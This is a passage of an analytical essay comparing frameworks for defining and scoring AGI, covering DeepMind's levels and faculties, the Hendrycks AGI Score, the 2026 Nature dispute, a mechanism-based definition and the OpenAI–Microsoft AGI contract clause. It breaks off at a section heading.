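| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless cars |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | – |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | – |

"Levels of AGI" also rates autonomy from 0 to 5, and this rating often differs from the one for generality. Waymo's cars score 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

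The objection applies more to the grid than to the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which is a matter of degree, but sorting systems into two columns, narrow and general, discards most of that information. AlphaGo and a driverless car both count as narrow, however much their ranges differ. The six performance levels are an improvement, but someone would still have to choose the tasks by listing the human cognitive domains before anyone could tell whether a system had mastered a majority of them.

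The psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a more radical objection in Scientific American: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities can work against each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If she is right, a single rating hides the differences that matter most, and reporting each ability separately would be better.

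### DeepMind's 2026 framework

DeepMind's later framework reports abilities separately. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, keeping the tasks private so that developers could not train on them. They would calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms for each faculty.

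A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want to examine that result further before drawing conclusions from it.

The comparison group has changed too, and is now a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill in question. Suppose 1,000 such adults try to diagnose illnesses from X-rays, and 20 of them are radiologists. A system that does worse than every radiologist but better than everyone else outperforms 98% of the sample. On the 2023 scale, which would compare it only with the radiologists, it would rank below Competent.

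Many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced that DeepMind was launching a public competition to fill them.

Burnell and colleagues keep the principle of capabilities over processes, stating that the framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how. They would judge memory, for example, by how well a system keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses.

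But the principle is hard to follow consistently when the aim is to measure separate faculties. If a system answers a history question by searching the internet, Burnell and colleagues do not count the answer as evidence of memory, so testers have to know how the system found it. Their full list of abilities also includes generating internal thoughts, which they admit may be "difficult or impossible to evaluate".

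## Scoring AGI by human cognitive abilities

DeepMind's 2026 framework explains how to profile a system's mental abilities, but it does not score any real system. Five months earlier, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and 32 colleagues had published *A Definition of AGI*, which does. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities and adds up the results to give an "AGI Score", with 100% counting as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

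### How psychologists found the abilities

The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Since the late 1990s, the designers of almost all major intelligence tests have drawn on it, explicitly or implicitly.

The theory rests on correlations between people's test scores. Suppose 1,000 people take two vocabulary tests and two tests of rotating shapes in the mind. The two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.64, and so do the two rotation tests, but a vocabulary test and a rotation test correlate at only 0.32. Factor analysis is a statistical method that infers from such correlations the hidden abilities, or factors, that could have produced them. Here, two factors would be enough, one for vocabulary and one for rotation. If each factor correlates at 0.8 with its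 own tests, two tests of the same kind should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two factors correlate with each other at 0.5, tests of different kinds should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Fourati (2025) explains in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that people who score well in one broad ability tend to score well in the others. CHC theory therefore has three levels: a general factor called g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as memory span, at the bottom.

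Factors describe differences between people. An ability that everyone in the sample had to the same degree would not show up as a factor, however important it was.

### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which includes smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include McGrew, leave these out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs, although 3% of their score depends on how natural an AI's voice sounds and how smoothly it converses. Each of their ten abilities counts for 10% of the total. The table shows each model's score out of 10 for each ability.

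| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
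| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

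GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, for which GPT-4 had scored nothing. Neither model earned any points for storing new long-term memories.

The definition is a list of tasks with pass marks rather than a fixed exam. For full marks in science, a model needs the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology, in exams that American students take at the end of secondary school. One of the reasoning tests is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern. A model must reach the 90th percentile of people for full marks on it.

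Those pass marks make 100% a higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks also require multivariable calculus, competition-level algebra and near-perfect recall of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days' worth of other experiences. Many graduates would lose points on all three. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a degree. They don't report what a sample of real adults would score, which would be the obvious way to check the threshold. Burnell and colleagues similarly complain that existing tests of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people.

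The scoring also depends on judgement, because anyone may grade a model using the best tests available at the time. Two graders can therefore reach different totals. Leaving the choice of tests open makes the definition harder for developers to game than a fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword questions in case a developer has trained on them. In a contract, this openness would be a drawback, because the two sides might produce different scores. The paper attaches no consequences to any score.

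### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* showed nothing newer than GPT-5. In September, AGI Society pointed out that nobody had directly tested GPT-6 Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Todd expected that GPT-5.4, if run inside software that let it work as an agent, would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but he doubted it would reach 100% on every ability.

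The leading models probably still lose points on vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 might add little to its AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that benchmark to the card-sorting task, which is worth one point out of 100. GPT-5 lost only three points on reasoning, so perfect reasoning would have raised its score from 57% to 60%.

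### Adding up an uneven profile

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, penalises weaknesses more heavily. A third option is to use only the lowest score.

Suppose system A scores 100% on eight abilities and 25% on the other two, while system B scores 80% on all ten.

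| Rule | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | (8 × 100 + 2 × 25) / 10 = 85% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | (100⁸ × 25²)^(1/10) ≈ 76% | 80% |
| Minimum | 25% | 80% |

A scores higher than B under the arithmetic mean and lower under the other two rules. If a contract defined AGI as a score of at least 80%, B would qualify under all three rules, but A would qualify only under the arithmetic mean.

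The choice of rule matters for measuring progress and for any threshold below 100%. It makes no difference at 100%, which requires full marks on everything under any of the rules. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system could average 95% with half marks on one ability, or 90% with no long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

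Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board, and that the arithmetic mean hides failures. He uses a formula that includes all three rules as special cases:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) as p goes from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58%, its total in an earlier version of the paper, to 24%.

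These figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% of full marks instead would have given about 39%, with no change in what either model could remember. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% in two versions. This is weak support, because there is no reason 20% on one test should mean the same as 20% on the other.

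A severe weakness in one ability can undermine others. An assistant that forgets each day's work can't manage a long project, however good it is at mathematics. But strict scoring rules give odd results for people. A deaf professor might score close to zero on auditory processing, and therefore close to zero overall if the overall score is the lowest individual score, yet nobody would doubt that she has general intelligence. The official threshold of 100% would exclude her too. A better rule might require full marks only on the abilities essential to general intelligence, but someone would have to decide which those are.

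### Workarounds for missing abilities

A language model can seem to remember last week's work if its user pastes in a record of it. The record goes into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as working memory. They give no credit for long-term memory when a model uses a long context this way, and they call it a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness. Internet search is another example because it can hide a model's tendency to make up facts when it has to rely on what it learned in training.

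Some of their reasons concern behaviour. Long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, an examiner could expose the workaround with a long enough test, for example by giving the model a month of work, without limiting what it keeps in its context, and then asking about the first day.

To test long-term storage rather than working memory, the examiner must ask the questions in a new session with external tools switched off. A model that could hold a month of work in its context and answer every question about it correctly would still score zero if it lost that context when the session ended. The score here depends partly on mechanism, because the examiner rejects a correct answer based on where the model stored the information.

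One can defend the new session on behavioural grounds, since real sessions end and people remember things afterwards. But this defence doesn't justify excluding a system that saves notes to a file and reads them at the start of the next session. One memory task is to tell an AI always to use the Oxford comma, then check a week later whether it still does so without a reminder. A system with good notes could pass, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that looking things up in private documents is still retrieval from a database, and so no substitute for the integrated memory that "genuine learning" requires. This is an objection to how the system works, and to make it behavioural, they would need to name something that a system with integrated memory can do and one with notes cannot.

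They are less strict about mechanism elsewhere. They ban search when testing whether a model makes up facts but allow it for questions about current affairs, such as who is president. They also accept that a computer generates an image differently from the way a person imagines or draws one, and judge only the picture.

Psychologists also take away people's notes and calculators to isolate one ability at a time. It is obvious what counts as an outside aid for a person, but a software developer decides what is part of the system, so the same notes file could be a separate tool in one product and a built-in memory in another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that a model would then become more intelligent whenever someone built better software around it, as if a person became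 more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

At most 14 points of GPT-5's score depend on this dispute, 10 for memory storage and 4 for avoiding made-up facts. Full credit for both workarounds would raise its arithmetic mean from 57% to 71% and its geometric mean from zero to about 65%, so the stricter the rule for combining scores, the more the result depends on what counts as a workaround.

### Whether human abilities fit machines

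CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. GPT-5's profile is already unlike a person's. An adult who got full marks in mathematics but could not remember anything from the day before would probably have a neurological disorder. Psychologists grouped narrow abilities together because they correlate in people. Those correlations may not exist in machines, in which case a high score on a few tasks would be weak evidence of ability in the rest of the group.

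Visual puzzles measure reasoning in most people, who see the shapes easily, but they may measure vision in a model, which would be a failure of construct validity. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. They infer that the models mainly had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by giving half of the marks for these puzzles to a version in words, but poor vision still lowers a model's scores for reasoning, working memory and speed as well as for visual processing.

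Hendrycks and colleagues accept that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tests but might not do so for AI, so they don't treat reasoning as a proxy for overall intelligence. They instead give every ability 10% because they do not know which ones matter most in machines. But how neutral equal weights are depends on the list of abilities. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

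Other experts also divide up the mind differently. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind list ten faculties, including attention and metacognition, which have no separate place among the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score. The DeepMind list leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the score.

A better reply is that the definition doesn't need to describe how machine abilities are organised. An AI meets it by being able to do what a well-educated adult can do, and a list of human abilities is a reasonable checklist for that. Someone who wants a new van that can do everything the old one did can check it against the old van's features, even if its engine is completely different. This reply defends the definition but makes testing much harder. Examiners who can't assume that the human correlations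 hold in machines have to test far more tasks for each ability, instead of relying on a small sample. They also need to look for abilities that all people share, which factor analysis could not have found. Useful abilities that machines have and people lack would still earn no points.

Even very similar tasks may need separate tests. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 96% to 98% of the simple prompts right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across groups of four closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%.

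Researchers could test whether machine abilities group together by giving many different systems the same tasks and analysing the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human intelligence tests, where the term refers to a general factor, g. Psychologists calculate g from the differences among many test-takers, and the AGI Score does not measure it. Two 2024 studies cited in *A Definition of AGI* found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. A general factor in machines might therefore mostly reflect the size of their training runs.

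## The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

GPT-5's score of 57% on the ten human abilities leaves it well short of AGI. Yet in February 2026, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science declared in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AGI had already arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal that it had not. Both sides were judging the leading language models of the time. They disagreed partly about what those models could do, and partly about whether anything besides ability should count.

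### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They don't think this sets an exact threshold. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that quotes their article at length, they instead rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

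According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California San Diego, they also say that general intelligence does not have to be perfect, cover every task, work as the human brain does or exceed human ability. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality, and no one can do everything.

Chen and colleagues want to judge whether machines understand things by the same standard we use for people. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their understanding from what they say and how they solve problems, and no single test settles the matter. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what we have observed. For example, a new mechanic who repairs one unfamiliar engine may have been lucky, but if she repairs fifty different ones, skill is a better explanation than luck.

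They sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Interrogators had already taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
2. The expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

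They believed the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third, because very few people reach it and nobody thinks the rest lack general intelligence.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A system could have the first without qualifying as the second. An ordinary adult has general intelligence but could not do most of the jobs that other people do, and many definitions of AGI demand much more than one ordinary adult can manage.

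### Replies to the usual objections

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. The prediction that they will fail can be tested. Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so a model that wins gold cannot be repeating stored answers. It might still be reusing familiar methods, since new olympiad problems often resemble old ones.

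Chen and colleagues admit that nobody can explain in detail how the models' abilities arose. Leon Bergen, one of the four co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", and he thinks this gap matters more as the systems become more capable. But the four still conclude that AGI has arrived, because people credited each other with intelligence for thousands of years without knowing what neurons were.

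Several of their other replies turn a question about mechanism into one about behaviour. They answer the objection that language models have no internal model of the world by saying that having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They answer the objection that language models need far more data than a child does by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess skill, but someone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence is the efficiency of learning would say the faster learner was more intelligent.

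They compare a model that acts only when asked to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent without setting its own goals. In the comments at Daily Nous, Will Conner argues that this reply barely engages with the objection. Some experts think general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them, so they would not accept that an oracle has it.

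The reply about bodies has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues defined AGI by the cognitive tasks people can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition. The word "almost" in the definition allows a system to miss some tasks, but they would have to say how many.

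### What the critics replied

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their response, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. A benchmark, by contrast, isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train a model on the test itself or on very similar material.

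Their best example is a medical study in which models still answered questions correctly without key information, yet became unstable when the questions changed in minor ways. If a doctor could diagnose a patient equally well without seeing the scan, we would wonder what the diagnosis was based on.

They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because companies can be slow to adopt a capable system and the figure is a forecast rather than a measurement of what any model can do. Chen and colleagues regard profit as a possible result of general intelligence, not as part of what it is.

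In the rest of their response, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare the inference from behaviour to behaviourism and argue that very different mechanisms can produce similar outputs. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then do the same with new ones, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

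Chen and colleagues could agree about the pigeons, which had learned one task. Their argument depends on success at many different tasks, from conversation to physics problems. As the list grows, it becomes harder to explain each success by a separate trick.

### The news-reliability study

The critics cite an experiment on judging news outlets, which Quattrociocchi helped to run, as evidence that language models reach human-like verdicts by a different process from humans. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) first gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and had them label each outlet reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared these labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites against fixed criteria.

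The models caught 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but did worse on reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of the reliable outlets and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These errors affected right-leaning outlets more than others.

Next, the researchers withheld the homepages and gave the models only web addresses. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models must have relied largely on what they had already learned about each outlet. This differs from reading and assessing the page, although a well-informed person would also recognise many outlets by name, and reputation is reasonable evidence of reliability.

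In the second part, 50 people untrained in fact-checking each assessed six Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, rated the site on each criterion, and said whether it was reliable. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the researchers compared the two groups on 27 sites.

The agents and the people both usually ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently put transparency about ownership in their top three. People rarely chose it and paid more attention to manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace careful judgement with statistical plausibility, and they call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

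The results support this conclusion less well than the critics suggest, for three reasons. First, the agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable, so this part of the study is a poor example of different processes producing similar outputs. Second, the people's verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, whereas the agents identified every unreliable site and used a criterion that professional fact-checkers favour. Even if the human process is the genuine one, it performed badly here. Third, when both groups ranked accuracy first, Loru and colleagues attributed the people's choice to deliberate reasoning and the agents' choice to word associations. The experiment measured rankings, and the difference in reasoning is their interpretation.

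Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that people often withheld judgement when evidence was mixed, while the models answered confidently. That would be an important difference, but the study's main text reports no measure of confidence, and its participants had to answer yes or no.

### What the models can do now

Part of the dispute is factual. The critics said language models could not cope reliably with new problems, struggled with long chains of reasoning, and needed people to set their tasks and correct their work. Models had already proved some open conjectures from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The critics discounted these proofs because they mostly recombined known techniques, and some of the problems may have stayed open only because few people had worked on them.

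Nobody can say that of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. It sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed several checking programs.

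The proof refutes the obscurity argument. It also rules out the simplest version of the parrot objection, since no training data could have contained the answer. The claim about recombining techniques may still hold. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began with a simpler kind of mathematics, then steered the work towards an area where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. But human mathematicians also make discoveries by combining known ideas, so recombination is no longer a strong reason to deny that a system is intelligent.

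The proof is weaker evidence on whether models can work without human direction, because Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search. Lean also catches every invalid step, and few jobs have such a checker. A model that writes a company's five-year strategy can make an error on the first day and build on it for weeks before anyone notices. The critics therefore need to narrow their claim about long tasks, but not abandon it. With an expert's guidance and automatic checking, a model can now contribute to an enormously long argument. The proof does not show that a model could run a long and messy project alone, and Todd thought the leading systems of early 2026 were worse at that than almost anyone.

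Other evidence also suggests that AI systems are getting better at novel problems. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, though those games also have fixed rules and definite solutions.

One of Chen and colleagues' premises is also out of date. They defended the models available in February on the understanding that these had not reached the third tier, and that it was unfair to demand revolutionary breakthroughs. A model has since contributed to such a breakthrough, at least in mathematics. This strengthens their conclusion, although they would have to decide how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge.

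Some people will take the form of the proof as a sign that Claude lacks understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Their inability to explain it doesn't settle what Claude understands.

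### Whether the process would matter anyway

Suppose a future model could do any intellectual job as well as a good professional, including for months at a time and in situations nobody had prepared it for. Chen and colleagues would have no doubt that it was generally intelligent, but it is less clear whether their critics would agree. The model would meet the original definition that the critics defend, which is robust and flexible competence. However, they also object to confusing intelligence with "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation", and the model might still be such an approximation.

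The more plausible version of their view treats mechanism as evidence. They write that similar behaviour does not show whether the underlying process supports good judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation. All three eventually show up in behaviour, so evidence about mechanism matters less as people test a system in more situations.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, goes further. Asked whether any performance could be good enough on its own to show intelligence, he answered, "No, of course not." He relies on Block's lookup table, which gives sensible replies without any intelligence. He also argues that an inference to the best explanation must take account of everything we know. He can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but a glance wouldn't be enough if he knew that many people were making imitation fruit. He thinks good answers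 are evidence of intelligence in a person, but not in a machine that engineers built to produce good answers.

Maudlin is right that using this information isn't prejudice, but some facts about a machine's origins matter more than others. If its developers trained it on questions like those in the test, that offers a rival explanation for a high score, whereas the fact that it runs on silicon does not. The rival explanation gets weaker when the machine succeeds at something nobody had done before.

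He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

No payment or legal duty depended on the outcome of this exchange. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that institutions that overestimate AI will give it too much trust and authority. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model's diagnoses should consider that risk, but it would learn more from the model's error rate on unusual patients than from whether the model counts as AGI.

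### A definition by mechanism

The critics object to definitions based on behaviour without offering a full alternative, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* offers one. It distinguishes human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from human-like intelligence (thinking the way people do). A system could have either without the other. True Intelligence is the human-like kind, so the paper may be addressing a different question from Chen and colleagues.

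The proposal argues that performance tests give engineers no guidance, and also makes a more general argument against them. A test score mixes ability with exposure. Nobody considers an adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about a subject she has never encountered. Likewise, a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because it never saw the relevant material, and it may pass only because it did see it. Outsiders can't correct for this because developers don't publish their training data. The three tiers of Chen and colleagues have the same problem, since a collection of tests shares the flaws of the tests in it.

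This is a good argument against relying on exam results, but a much weaker one against relying on success at a previously unsolved problem. The paper also cites the very low scores of leading models on ARC-AGI-2, but that evidence is out of date because GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The proposal also cites an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks as evidence that models are becoming more specialised rather than more general. Until early 2024, a single factor accounted for as much as 92% of the differences in the models' performance, and this later fell to about 64%. But the factor describes how models differ from one another, so its share could fall even if every model got better at everything, as long as they improved at different rates.

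The definition has six components, five of which come with a way to check for them. The table summarises these checks and the paper's verdict on a leading language model that takes in text, images and sound.

| Component | What the system needs | How to check | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embodied sensory fusion | One shared representation of at least two kinds of input, one of them learned through its own actions | It transfers learning between them without retraining, and responds to the effects of what it does | No |
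| Core directives | Basic drives from which it derives its own goals | It keeps exploring when outside rewards stop | No |
| Dynamic schemata | Organised knowledge that it updates with experience | It can revise one piece without full retraining, and apply what it knows in a new field | No |
| Multi-expert architecture | Specialised parts that influence one another | It solves tasks where one part's information must constrain another's work | Partial |
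| Orchestration layer | Central control that monitors its thinking | It notices and corrects its own errors without prompting | Partial |

The sixth component is interconnectedness, a property of the whole, for which the paper has no independent measure. A system's level is how many of the five checkable components it has. Level 5 is necessary for True Intelligence, but the paper leaves open whether it is enough.

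### Checking for the components

The checks in the last two columns all test behaviour, which is open to objection in a paper that argues against defining intelligence by behaviour. The paper partly concedes this, but argues that only a system with the right structure could pass the checks, whereas many kinds of system could get a high exam score. For example, it claims that a system can revise a single piece of knowledge only if it stores that knowledge in a form it can find and change.

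A model that keeps notes in a file could pass the behavioural check by editing one note. The paper would reject this, on the ground that outside storage changes what a model can look up but not how its knowledge is organised. The behavioural check is therefore not sufficient, because the examiner also has to know where the knowledge is stored.

For that reason, the proposal also requires structural evidence. Researchers would identify the internal activity that seems to carry out a function, then suppress or alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with its representation of California. But finding one intermediate step in one answer is much easier than finding everything that makes up an "orchestration layer". According to the paper, the definition can't be applied to trained networks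 until this kind of research progresses.

The paper's own ratings are based on published descriptions, not tests, and put the language model at "1 at most". Even that seems too high. Under the paper's rules, a system counts as having the fourth component only if it has the first or the third, and the fifth only if it has both the third and the fourth. The language model has neither the first nor the third, so its level should be zero.

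Two much older designs, Soar and LIDA, reach Level 3. They come from a research tradition that builds programs out of separate modules for functions such as memory and decision-making. The paper accepts that today's language models are far more capable than either. It considers this the point of its classification, since a system's ability no longer indicates what kind of architecture it has.

The definition ranks a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis below programs that could not come close to doing so. That may be useful to know for a scientist who wants to build something that thinks as people do, but it would be a serious defect for a regulator.

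A developer could also leave out the core directives and build an extremely powerful system that never reaches Level 5. Safety is a good reason to leave them out, since the drives the paper first proposed included self-preservation and acquiring resources, which it acknowledges AI safety researchers consider hazardous. The paper now requires only a limited drive to secure enough resources, but a company that took the hazard seriously might still build a system with no drives of its own.

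## The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights under its agreement with OpenAI if OpenAI built AGI. The companies changed the terms three times. In every version but the last, an early verdict that AGI had arrived would mainly have helped OpenAI, and a late one would mainly have helped Microsoft.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Evidence | Who decided | Effect of a verdict |
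| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Comparisons with human workers | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Profit forecasts as well | OpenAI | OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access |
| October 2025, reaffirmed in February 2026 | A contractual definition that the announcements did not quote | Whatever the panel accepted | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue payments, exclusive rights and access to research methods would end |
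| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on AGI | None needed | Nobody | None on payments |

### The charter and the 2019 contract

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to build AGI to benefit humanity. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition appears behavioural, since a system could be better than people at a job before any employer used it. But Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of whether anyone could measure this without deploying the system. If not, the evidence would have to come from the outcomes of deployment.

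In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a commercial licence and the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". According to a complaint by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, reproduced by HackerNoon, OpenAI's website also stated that Microsoft's licences excluded AGI.

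The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against both companies. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI almost exactly as the charter does, except that the charter's "systems" became "a highly autonomous system". The change could matter if a thousand specialised programs together outperformed people at most work but each could do only one job. The charter arguably covers such a collection, but the contract seems to require a single system that can do all of that work.

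OpenAI's board had the power to decide that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI stood to gain from that decision. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft also had some protection. GeekWire found in court filings that Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure.

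### The $100 billion test

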